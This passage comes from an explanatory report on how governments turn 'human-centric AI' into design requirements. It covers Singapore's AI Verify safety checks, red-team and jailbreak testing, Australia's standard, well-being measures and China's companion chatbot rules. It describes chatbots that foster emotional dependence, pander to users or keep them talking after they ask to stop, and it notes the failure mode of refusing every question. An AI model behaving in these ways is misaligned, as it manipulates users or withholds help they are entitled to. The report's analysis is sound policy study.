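The difference in design is fairly small. A team following the Commission's text would add a way to request a review, and the office would have to pay someone to do it, whereas a team relying on PDPC's definition alone could leave both out.

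### Is the word too vague to exclude anything?

A sceptic might say that a word with five meanings rules nothing out, because a company can pick whichever meaning its product already satisfies. In Singapore's framework, software that estimates hospital bills counts as human-centric partly because it saves staff some tedious calculations. The Commission's hope for a European brand gives companies a commercial reason to use the word loosely.

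*Human-centric AI* (2024), an article in the journal AI and Society, proposes to remedy this by explicitly naming the stakeholders or communities whose values should count. It offers two frameworks for doing so. Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others. "Maximum feasible participation", a phrase from 1960s American anti-poverty policy, is the idea that the people a programme serves should help to run it. In the welfare office, this would presumably bring claimants into the discussion about appeals. It would not guarantee them an appeal, since most claimants are happy with the software and might vote to spend the money on something else.

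The word "human-centric" is vague, but some governments have given it specific meanings, and these are the best reply to the sceptic. The Japanese ministries tell businesses not to develop AI for the purpose of manipulating people's decisions or emotions. That excludes a gambling app that works on impulses the player is unaware of, even if the player enjoys it. The Commission's demand for redress excludes the benefits system.

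The objection is stronger against Article 1 of the AI Act, because legislators could delete "human-centric" from the article without removing any of its protections. It also applies to some extent to the PDPC's definition, which lets companies decide how much weight to give the primary consideration.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters defends open wording differently, arguing that risks and society's tolerance for them both change. That supports revising a standard often more than it supports having none. Food regulators change contaminant limits as evidence comes in, but they can still reject a shipment that exceeds the current limit.

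### Does it wrongly leave out animals and the environment?

Other critics understand the word but reject the idea behind it. Stellinga and colleagues (2025) argue that putting humans at the centre "seems misplaced" during an ecological crisis. They say climate change and the loss of species happened because people consistently put their own needs above those of the natural world, an attitude they call human exceptionalism. If they are right, governments that ask for human-centric AI are asking engineers to adopt the same attitude.

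The causal part of this argument is questionable. Climate change also hurts people, and will hurt future generations more, so one could equally blame it on putting some people's short-term interests first. A government that gave proper weight to everyone's interests, including those of people not yet born, would have good reason to cut emissions. But considering only people's interests would do little to protect animals, because people can often harm them without losing anything themselves.

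Rodilosso, writing in the philosophy journal Topoi, separates two ideas that critics tend to merge: that people inevitably see the world from a human position, and anthropocentrism, which gives humans moral priority. Someone can accept the first and still give moral consideration to animals and ecosystems, so Rodilosso thinks AI ethics can stay human-centred without excluding them, though he admits that this is "far from unproblematic". His argument shows only that governments could use the word this way, not that they do.

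To some extent they do, at least on the environment. The Japanese ministries include sustainability in the human-centric principle and suggest smaller AI models as one way to achieve it. Three months earlier, Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters had put environmental impact under innovation instead. Article 1 of the EU AI Act mentions environmental protection, and the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces count serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident", alongside a person's death.

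Animals get much less attention. The European Commission's 2019 text asks developers to take "other sentient beings" into account. The Commission's web page on the guidelines says "other living beings", which would also include plants. Neither version specifies how much these beings should count.

Suppose an AI system lets a farm keep a fifth more hens in each barn without endangering workers, and makes eggs cheaper for everyone. Under PDPC's definition and the human-centric sections of the Japanese texts, the developer has no reason to consider the hens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should consider them but may still go ahead. The critics are therefore largely right about animals, but several governments have already at least partly addressed their concerns about the environment.

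## How is safety turned into requirements across the AI lifecycle?

Governments disagree about whether safety is part of "human-centric" AI or a separate principle, but they all want it, and Singapore has turned it into requirements in unusual detail. It began with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), which accompanied the 2020 edition of the Model Framework. PDPC and IMDA developed the guide with a World Economic Forum centre so that companies could compare their governance practices with the framework's recommendations. A company could do well on that comparison without anyone having tested its product. Two years later, Singapore added a framework that also covers testing.

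### AI Verify: from principle to evidence

IMDA and PDPC released a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. It consists of a checklist and software for running tests. The current checklist, IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, divides each of 11 principles into outcomes, processes and evidence. An outcome is what the company wants to achieve, a process is a step towards it, and the evidence is what the company can use to prove it took that step. For each process, the company ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary.

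The safety principle, for example, is that AI should not cause people harm, "particularly physical harm". One outcome under this principle is that the system tolerates faults. One process for achieving that outcome is to design the surrounding software to handle cases where the model fails or has little confidence in its answer. The evidence is documentation that the model produces a confidence score and that the system can fall back on a backup server or "sensible default behaviour". This is specific enough for an engineer to build, though someone still has to decide what a sensible default is.

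The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, publishes the tools. Its web page, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, gives the number of checks for each principle:

| Principle | Checks |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 10 |
| Safety | 17 |
| Security | 14 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 |
| Accountability | 14 |
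| Human agency and oversight | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 |
| Total | 106 |

The PDF edition has 112 checks, again including 17 for safety. Part of the difference is in fairness, where the PDF has 11 checks. Five of these apply only to traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from past data.

IMDA marks only five of those 112 as technical testing, in which a tester runs software on the system and records the results. Two of the five check for harmful output. The others measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, how error rates differ between groups, and how far accuracy drops when the tester adds noise or typing errors to the input.

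The remaining 107 are process checks, which a company passes by producing documents such as a policy, a log or a contract. Some of these documents record a test. For example, a company that keeps a spare model server needs "internal documentation of physical testing", but IMDA doesn't ask for a test score.

On 29 May 2025 IMDA extended AI Verify to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The earlier checklist had six safety outcomes, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process*. IMDA raised the number to ten by adding regular testing for harmful output, measures against illegal or harmful content, records of where content came from, and sound test methods. In the same month NIST (2025), the American standards institute, published a document matching AI Verify to its own guidance on generative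 AI, which should let a company use much of the same evidence for both.

Six of the 17 safety checks apply only to generative AI, and they include the only technical test of safety. The maker of a robot that runs on traditional AI can therefore complete the safety section with documents alone, although the robustness section has a technical test that applies to the robot.

### What satisfies a safety check

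In its technical check, 4.1.1, IMDA tells companies to collect questions that "can solicit possible harms including toxic output" and put them to the system. Companies should also red team the system, which means having people attack it to make it misbehave. They should run these tests in a secure environment and at several points in the lifecycle, especially before launch. Documented results from a tool such as Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source testing kit, satisfy the check.

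Check 4.3.1 covers the risks of a particular use. The company has to document what the model is for, what it can't do and how the company has adapted it. The company also needs a "plan to halt development or deployment if it poses unacceptable risk".

For the risk that remains, check 4.7.1 calls for companies to "document the assessment of the residual risk and provide reasons for the tolerance level". A company can meet this check with a written assessment and reasons, whatever level of risk it has decided to tolerate.

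For check 4.1.1, IMDA gives the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team as examples of people who might judge whether the scores are acceptable. If the system were the medicine chatbot, none of them would be a patient. IMDA does suggest consulting affected communities about the definition of fairness, where feasible. For risks that are hard to measure, it suggests telling the people affected, which is not the same as consulting them. If human interests are the primary consideration, one would expect the people who bear a risk to have some say in how large it may be.

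### One robot, from first data to retraining

Many of AI Verify's checks repeat measures that PDPC had explained at more length in the Model Framework. PDPC's warehouse robot, which must not learn that people always wear white coats, appears there only as an example of testing. But it is useful to follow such a robot through the whole lifecycle, because each measure forces its designers to decide something. (The details beyond the coats are invented.)

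The first measure is data lineage, the record of where data came from, how people collected and changed it, and how it moved through the company. A team can trace data back to its source, forward from its source, or both. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks report to their regulators, labels its datasets so that staff can trace an inconsistency to its origin. A supplier might offer the robot's designers two million images of warehouse workers from a mix of unknown sites. PDPC doesn't rule out such untraceable data, but advises companies to assess and manage the risk. If the designers accept the images and the robot turns out to be bad at recognising people who crouch, they may never find out why.

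The team then checks the data for bias, of which PDPC describes two common types. Selection bias occurs when the data do not represent the setting in which the system will work. For example, weekday traffic in Singapore's business district includes too few bicycles to represent the transport available nationwide. Measurement bias occurs when the recording device skews the data.

For the robot, the team has to decide which people the images must include, such as night cleaners, visitors and wheelchair users. It should set aside images of each group before training and use them to test the model on each group separately. It also has to keep some sensitive information that it might prefer to delete. PDPC warns that removing attributes too early makes bias harder to find. For example, if the team deletes every mention of wheelchairs, it can't check how the robot treats wheelchair users.

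The acceptable difference between groups depends on what the system does. pymetrics, a company that makes software for assessing job applicants, uses a rule from American employment law. If a model selects 50 out of 100 men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 women, or pymetrics does not deploy it. But a robot that detected wheelchair users only 80% as often as other people would be dangerous. PDPC gives no figure for such cases, so the robot's designers have to set one.

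Robustness is a system's ability to work correctly when the input is faulty or conditions are difficult. A team can test for errors that it foresees, such as a dirty lens. Adversarial testing looks for a wider range of unexpected inputs, since a change too small for a person to see can sometimes make a model go wrong. This is expensive, and PDPC lets companies reserve it for the features that carry the most risk, especially in systems open to the public. The designers must choose those features and decide whether the model may keep learning after launch. A model that keeps learning can adapt to changes such as a new warehouse layout, but it will then differ from the one they tested.

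Because no model can be perfectly robust, PDPC also suggests testing whether a system "fails gracefully". A warehouse robot that recognised only workers in white coats would fail badly, since it might treat a worker in a green shirt as a fixed obstacle or as no obstacle at all. Testing with shirts of many colours would catch that fault, but some faults will be missed, so the designers also have to decide what the robot does when it is unsure. Stopping for every shape it can't classify would mean many stops for cardboard boxes and fewer parcels shipped, but a robot that kept going could hurt someone. A company that took paragraph 2.7(b) seriously would accept many unnecessary stops.

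Traceability means documenting an AI system's decisions, and the data and processes behind them, in an understandable way. PDPC suggests an audit trail and a recorder for all incoming data, like the one in a self-driving car. Designers have to decide what to record and for how long. Continuous video would help an investigator after a collision, but it would also let a manager track how long workers spend on toilet breaks. PDPC lets companies limit traceability to certain features, depending on the likelihood and severity of harm, their experience with the model, and their industry's rules.

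After launch, the warehouse changes when a new uniform arrives or a new shift pattern brings more people onto the floor at once. To follow PDPC's advice on monitoring and tuning, the team has to decide which measurement triggers retuning with fresh data and what the robot does in the meantime. In AI Verify, IMDA suggests alerting administrators when performance crosses a threshold and pausing the system if that is safe. The company should then re-examine decisions the system made while it was performing below standard.

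PDPC warns, however, that data that have already passed through a model can reinforce its bias. If the robot's logs record people in green as shelving, retraining on those logs will reinforce the mistake, so someone has to label at least some of the images by hand.

### Generative AI: more ways to fail, and no common pass mark

A robot has one main way to hurt people, but a chatbot's users can ask it anything. Singapore's first comprehensive response was AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, from 2024, which has nine dimensions, from accountability to "AI for Public Good". Its safety advice covers several stages of the lifecycle:

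- During development, companies should assess the risks of the particular use and adopt common safety practices. These include training on human feedback, filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, and retrieval, which links the model to trusted sources that it can cite.
- At release, they should publish something like a food label, with the types of training data, test results, safety measures, known risks and intended use.
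- After release, they should let outsiders report weaknesses, fix them within a set time (90 days is typical for software), and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

The foundation also wants independent testers to check the companies' work. The two main methods are red teaming and benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions). It wrote that both "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of safety. A year later IMDA built AI Verify's technical safety test on the same two methods. They were probably the best option available, but a company that passes the test should not treat the result as proof that its system is safe.

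IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gave more detailed instructions in January 2026. The voluntary kit covers five risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots: false or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick the application into ignoring its safeguards. Testers first examine the output of the whole application, then test components such as the filters, particularly if the output is disappointing.

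Two of the tests also measure helpfulness, to find out whether an application is too cautious. This is useful because a medicine chatbot could get a perfect score for undesirable content by refusing every question.

IMDA asks companies to set a threshold for each risk before they test, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. It rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs greater accuracy than one that answers general customer enquiries, and it concludes that "each organisation must determine its own safety threshold or baseline". That reason supports a different threshold for each use, but not for each organisation. If two hospitals use the same application for the same kind of patients, a health regulator could set one threshold for both. The 2024 framework had already mentioned mandatory accuracy thresholds for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis.

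### What happened when outsiders tested real systems

Some of the kit's advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, the tester had to be an outsider, and the work had to be technical testing, "not process compliance". Testers also had to examine the whole application, not only the model. A hospital's system is still unsafe if it connects a sound model to an out-of-date patient database.

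AI Verify Foundation reports that participants found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications open to the public. Most used questions specific to their own case, often along with red teaming or simulated conversations.

Judging the answers was also difficult. People are slow and expensive, so many testers used a second language model instead. The foundation considers this necessary at scale, but says people must calibrate the second model. It also recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final answers, and considers this essential for AI agents.

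The operator of Singapore's Changi Airport had two firms test AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions. One used automated red teaming and the other ran simulation tests. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that there was no standard benchmark for the robustness of public chatbots or for interpreting the results, and that the chatbot's platform was upgraded during the tests. Results from before an upgrade therefore described a version that travellers were no longer using. This second problem is likely to be common, since companies update such products often.

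AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants also asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. This request suggests that testers cannot count on such agreement today. If the result depends on which firm a company hires, passing an external test is a weak design requirement. Participants also wanted accreditation for testing firms, and the foundation's programme for this followed in May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

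The pilot is good evidence of how difficult testing is, but much weaker evidence of how safe such applications are, because the summary of its findings covers methods and leaves out how many of the 17 applications had serious faults. In addition, twelve of them served internal users, and most had a person in the loop.

### Australia's numbered criteria

Australia instead set requirements for its own public service. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced a technical standard for government AI in July 2025. The standard has 42 statements and 148 criteria, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*. Each statement describes what an agency needs to do, and each criterion under it is either required or recommended. The chapters of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* follow the lifecycle, from design and data through training,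 evaluation and monitoring to decommissioning.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* sets exact criteria for testing specified behaviour. Criterion 95 requires a person to verify the design of the tests. Criterion 96 requires the agency to test performance against metrics it defined in advance. Criterion 97 requires a test of whether people can actually control the system, whereas the matching check in AI Verify requires only a document that defines their role. Criterion 100 requires testers to verify that the system logs errors and changes, including who made each change and when.

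The standard is formally stricter than AI Verify because an agency must satisfy every required criterion to meet it. It also affects some companies outside government, since the Digital Transformation Agency holds agencies accountable even when a contractor builds the system and expects that suppliers may have to adopt the standard too. A company that wants the contract then has a commercial reason to build in the logs and controls.

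However, the criteria in Statement 27 set no pass marks either. Each agency chooses its own metrics in advance and could choose undemanding ones. The standard also excludes "automated decision-making" unless an agency chooses to apply the standard to it, so benefits software that follows fixed rules would probably not be covered, however much harm its mistakes caused.

### Can an unsafe system pass?

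A company can meet some of the robustness requirements in AI Verify by documenting a risk without reducing it. In one outcome, IMDA wants companies to review what might make a system inaccurate and whether the consequences could be damaging. In the next, it wants them to consider whether the system's own operation could undermine the assumptions behind it. IMDA lists the same process and evidence for both, word for word. Companies describe the system's intended uses, risks and limitations, for example in a model card, which is a short fact sheet about a model. A robot's maker could write "may not detect people in dark clothing" on the card, tick "yes" for both outcomes and leave the robot running among people in dark clothing.

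A technical test is harder to pass with words alone, but it covers only what it measures. Resaro's *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray* describes a careful test, in which the testing firm used real X-rays close to those in routine use, compared the system with working radiologists, and added typical image faults that medical professionals had verified. A hospital learns a lot from such a test, but not how the system handles faults that the test left out.

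A safety test also needs enough questions to catch rare faults. Suppose the medicine chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000. If its 300 test questions are a fair sample, the chance that all 300 answers are safe is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%, so the chatbot will probably pass. If it then answers 50,000 questions a month, about 50 of those answers will be dangerous. The tester would need roughly 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

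AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that Project Moonshot users choose how many prompts to run and get a grade from A to E. An A on 20 prompts is very weak evidence that an app has no rare but deadly fault.

Defenders of checklists can reply that documents make a later audit possible. If the robot injures someone, an investigator with the right records can find out which version was running, what data the team had trained it on and who approved it. Without those records, the cause may stay unknown and the next robot may have the same fault. A written risk assessment also makes it harder for a company to claim in court that it didn't know about a risk, and the injured worker's lawyer could use the model card about dark clothing in the same way.

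This is a good reply where someone with authority reads the documents. Symphony AyasdiAI, one of the companies in PDPC's framework, sells software that automatically records how American banks build their forecasting models. The banks need these records to prove to the Federal Reserve that their models are accurate and defensible, so good records alone don't protect a bank whose model is bad.

Outside review before an accident is less certain in Singapore, at least outside regulated industries. The PDPC says that an algorithm should be audited only at a regulator's request, as part of a forensic investigation, and only if the audit is necessary to discover how the algorithm works. AI Verify's documents are also meant for external auditors, but a company that uses AI Verify voluntarily can decide not to hire one, in which case the first outsider to read the documents may be someone investigating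 an accident.

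## How is well-being turned into a design requirement?

Governments mostly ask companies to consider well-being and to document that they did. The main exception is companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner. China now has binding rules on how these chatbots must behave.

Well-being is harder to specify than safety. A painkiller has a maximum dose that holds for most adults, but there is no such figure for conversation with a chatbot. An hour every evening may be good for someone who is housebound and bad for a student who would otherwise have gone out. The effects are also slow. A tester can spot a dangerous dose in a single answer, but loneliness can build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. People also sometimes choose what makes their lives worse. If a user gives up sleep to keep chatting, a company that judges its product by hours of use will count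 that as a success.

### Three measures that can disagree

A team can measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with the product or with their lives. It can also look at whether people get what they want, which companies usually infer from behaviour such as renewing a subscription. Or it can use objective indicators, which an outsider could verify, such as hours of sleep or the number of friends someone met this week.

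Suppose 1,000 people who live alone subscribe to a companion app. After three months they rate it 4.6 out of 5, and 900 of them renew. Their sleep trackers show that they sleep 35 minutes less a night, and they see friends half as often. The app does very well on satisfaction and fulfilled preferences but badly on the objective indicators. If 400 of those who renewed also say they wish they used the app less, even their preferences are mixed.

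Each measure has a known weakness. People can get used to a worse life and still call themselves content. They can also want something because they don't know what it will do to them. Objective indicators avoid both problems, but using them means assuming that seeing friends, for example, is good for everyone, including people who like being alone. Japan's council wanted people to decide for themselves what well-being means, and a team that relied only on sleep and social contact would be making that decision for them.

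The disagreement also occurs in practice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people talked to chatbots for four weeks. Those with a warm, friend-like version found it less engaging over time but grew more attached to it, and their psychosocial health did not improve.

### What AI Verify asks about people

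AI Verify, Singapore's testing checklist, covers well-being under the last of its 11 principles, on inclusive growth and societal and environmental well-being. The principle's description follows the OECD's *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (Principle 1.1)* almost word for word. An older edition, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, had one check for this principle. IMDA's web page now gives the number of checks as six, but the PDF edition has two, only one of which concerns individuals.

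Under check 11.1.1, the company needs a process for determining that its system benefits the environment, where applicable. IMDA suggests monitoring energy use and waste. Under check 11.2.1, the company needs a process for determining that the system benefits "people and society", for example an assessment of its effects on life, health, work and skills. IMDA suggests stakeholder interviews and impact studies for this.

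IMDA accepts weaker evidence about the impact on people than about the impact on the environment. It asks for documents showing "consideration and measurement" of environmental impact, but only "consideration" of the impact on individuals and society. Its examples of what to consider are people's ability to learn and make decisions, the number and quality of jobs, creative industries, and discriminatory norms. They don't include sleep, loneliness or satisfaction with life, and the maker of the companion app could meet the requirement by documenting only that it had considered the effect on jobs.

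That company would learn more from two checks under other principles. Under accountability, check 9.11.1 has companies compare the impact of their system with that of an alternative without AI, which for a companion app might be a telephone befriending service. Under transparency, check 1.1.3 requires evidence that users know there is no human behind the content "with whom they might form a relationship". IMDA suggests interviewing people after a test session, or recording sessions and looking for behaviour that reveals a misunderstanding. A tester can do this, but people who know they are talking to a machine can still become attached to it, as the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did.

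### Disclosure, opting out and complaints

The Model Framework offers more to people affected by automated decisions. A company can tell customers that it uses AI, how a decision may affect them and whether they can get it reversed. In PDPC's example, a lender tells applicants that their credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse them too, and that further evidence of creditworthiness could change the decision. PDPC suggests the same standard of disclosure as for human decisions. It also recommends plain language and lists several readability formulas, such as Flesch-Kincaid, that give writers a score to aim for.

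Whether to let people opt out of an AI service is up to the company. PDPC lists six factors:

- the degree of risk or harm to the individual
- whether the decision is reversible
- whether there is another way to make the decision
- what that alternative would cost
- how complex and inefficient it would be to run both
- whether an opt-out is technically feasible

Harm and reversibility are the only factors that directly concern the person affected. The rest mostly concern the company's convenience, and PDPC does not rank them. A company that decides against offering an opt-out should consider another form of recourse, such as a channel for reviewing decisions.

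PDPC also encourages companies to set up a feedback channel, perhaps under their data protection officer, where customers can raise queries and correct wrong data about themselves. When a fully automated decision has a material effect, PDPC says "it would be reasonable" to let a person review it. It leaves companies to work out which effects are material.

These measures work best when a decision has disadvantaged someone and that person knows it. A rejected borrower can ask for a review, but someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends has no decision to contest and may not connect the change with the app. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" feature, which PDPC cites as an example, has the same limit. It tells users, for instance, that a post ranks highly because they often interact with the person who wrote it, and links to settings that change the feed. This gives users some control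 over what they see, but does not help them judge whether two hours of scrolling did them any good.

### IEEE 7010, a method for measuring it

The engineers' association IEEE published a method for this in 2020, called IEEE 7010. NIST lists a paper on it by Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues among its references. IEEE 7010 is a voluntary recommended practice, and its core is a well-being impact assessment with five activities. The maker of the companion app might carry them out as follows:

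1. **Analyse users and other stakeholders.** The team writes down what the app is for, who will use it, who else it could affect and how. It then asks those people whether the list is right. Subscribers' friends and relatives belong on it, although they never open the app.
2. **Choose indicators.** The team puts together a dashboard from areas of life such as health, community, work and satisfaction with life. It might combine a standard loneliness questionnaire with hours of sleep and the number of evenings spent with other people.
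3. **Plan the data collection and carry it out.** The team measures new subscribers before they start, then again after one, three and six months.
4. **Analyse the data and use them to improve the system.** If sleep falls most among people who chat after midnight, the team could stop the app from sending notifications at night.
5. **Repeat.** The team measures again after the change, and keeps doing so as the app and its users change.

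This requires much more than AI Verify's check, because the company has to collect data on people's lives and look at several measures together. The dashboard would show the sleep loss that the app's ratings concealed. However, IEEE 7010 does not set an acceptable level for any indicator, so a company could find the sleep loss, record it and leave the app unchanged.

It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. If subscribers join in September and feel lonelier by December, the cause could be the app or the winter. To find out, the team would need to compare them with similar people who don't have the app, and few companies have a commercial reason to set up such a comparison.

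### China's rules on companion chatbots

In the last days of 2025, China published draft rules against addiction and other psychological harm from chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described them as a marked expansion of the country's AI governance, which had early on focused on online content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives its English title as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services.

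The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt as long as they do not provide such interaction. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by a Japanese law firm, providers have these duties, among others:

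- **Purpose.** They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction (Article 10).
- **Emotional dependence.** They may not pander to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships (Article 8). If they notice signs of excessive dependence, they must remind the user, for example in a pop-up window, that the content comes from an AI (Article 18).
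- **Usage reminders.** After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time (Article 18).
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to stop, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold on to them (Article 19).
- **Crisis response.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).
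- **Minors.** They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under age. They need a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and parents must be able to receive alerts, block characters and limit spending (Article 14).
- **Older users.** They must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and answer requests for help promptly (Article 15).
- **Complaints.** They need an easy way to complain, with a stated deadline for a reply (Article 21).

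Latham & Watkins' summary ties the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but in the full text it applies to every user.

Some of these are design requirements in the strict sense, because a tester can check whether a chatbot meets them. The tester can chat for two hours and see whether the reminder appears, then type "stop" and see whether the chatbot stops. "Excessive dependence" is much harder to check, because the rules do not define it. A provider has to decide whether it means four hours a day, cancelled plans with friends, or distress when the service is down. Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment must cover usage times and how the provider identifies users in crisis, but the rules set no passing standard for either.

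The final version is less strict than the draft in places. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft required providers to bring in human operators in cases of suicide or self-harm, and banned services that simulate family members for elderly users. Neither provision is in the final text, which does not specify the form of intervention and forbids virtual relatives only for minors.

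The special protections depend mainly on age. The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes adding mental condition as a criterion. Without that criterion, a 35-year-old with severe depression gets the same product as everyone else until the provider notices something wrong. But a company would have to learn about users' mental health to protect it, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot company that they are depressed.

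### What the trials found

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, so a survey that finds more loneliness among heavy users does not show that chatbots caused it. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and two large ones from 2025 and 2026 are the most informative.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for fourteen days and half for one. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

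The effect is small, and participants' emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly during the fourteen days. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. The control group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem but can't remove it. Still, the result is striking because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that without it they had gone back to asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help.

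To study the chatbot's manner, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, the main measure of attachment, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month. Participants also felt less and less understood. Helpfulness did not differ between the two kinds. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model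 released in 2025 was already somewhat warm by the same measure.

Companion chatbots do better in smaller experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that talking to a companion temporarily relieves loneliness, more than watching YouTube does and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion felt better than students without one. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

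These findings are compatible because a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely this evening and also replace a phone call that would have helped them more over a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) fits this pattern. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but such a link is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

### Do the trials support China's duties?

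The evidence supports some of these duties, most strongly the ban on fostering emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues showed that a developer can increase attachment by changing the chatbot's manner, without making it more helpful or improving users' psychosocial health. The average effect was modest, though, at six points out of 100, and far from addiction. The trial also suggests that a regulator could compare two versions of a product to see whether the one users miss more also does more for them.

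The two-hour reminder has much weaker support. Participants in the British trial became more attached with at most ten minutes of use a day, so they would never have seen the reminder. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of giving up AI did not depend on how long people normally used it each day, but was larger for those who had had their accounts longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) likewise argues from earlier research that high usage alone can't explain the outcomes. A reminder may still help someone who has lost track of time, but neither of the two large trials tested one, and a pop-up is a far weaker intervention than two weeks without AI.

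China's rules also largely exempt the uses covered by the better evidence on loneliness. That evidence, the trial by Zhao and colleagues, concerns general assistants that people use mainly for work and information. If the finding holds up, a regulator concerned about loneliness would have to look at these assistants too, though it is less obvious what to require of them. An assistant could suggest asking a colleague, but most users would find that irritating.

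The trials provide almost no evidence about crisis response. If one user in 20,000 reached a suicidal crisis in a given month, we would expect about 0.1 cases in a four-week trial with 2,028 people. The argument for this duty is based on the severity of the harm and on the deaths of young users that have led to lawsuits. That is a sufficient reason to require some response, but it doesn't show which response works. The British results also provide little evidence about virtual partners for minors, since the participants were all adults.

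### Is this paternalism?

Someone can accept all the evidence and still object to such rules because how an adult spends the evening is not the business of a government or a software company. The state does not tell people to stop reading novels at three in the morning or warn them against a bad marriage. A widower who prefers his chatbot to the neighbours may know his own life better than a regulator who measures his loneliness. The objection is strongest when well-being means objective indicators, since the regulator then overrules what people say and what they choose.

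辛 (2026) compares American rules with the Chinese draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and finds this disagreement in the laws themselves. In this account, the laws of New York and California treat an AI companion as a neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship they want, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach starts from the assumption that users are vulnerable.

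Defenders of the rules can reply that many of the duties help users make better-informed choices while leaving the decision to them. Someone who sees a reminder after two hours can close it and carry on. A rule that the chatbot must stop when told to enforces the user's choice. The British trial strengthens this reply because it found that people's first impressions overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot later. Someone who buys a year's subscription after one delightful conversation is therefore choosing freely, but with poor information.

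The reply does not cover contacting a user's family during a crisis. This overrides the user's wishes, and a defender has to justify it by the danger to life. It may also backfire, since users who know that the app might call their family have a reason not to mention suicidal thoughts. The reply partly covers the ban on pandering to users. The ban protects people from a technique they may not notice, but it also takes a product off the market that some adults would knowingly buy.

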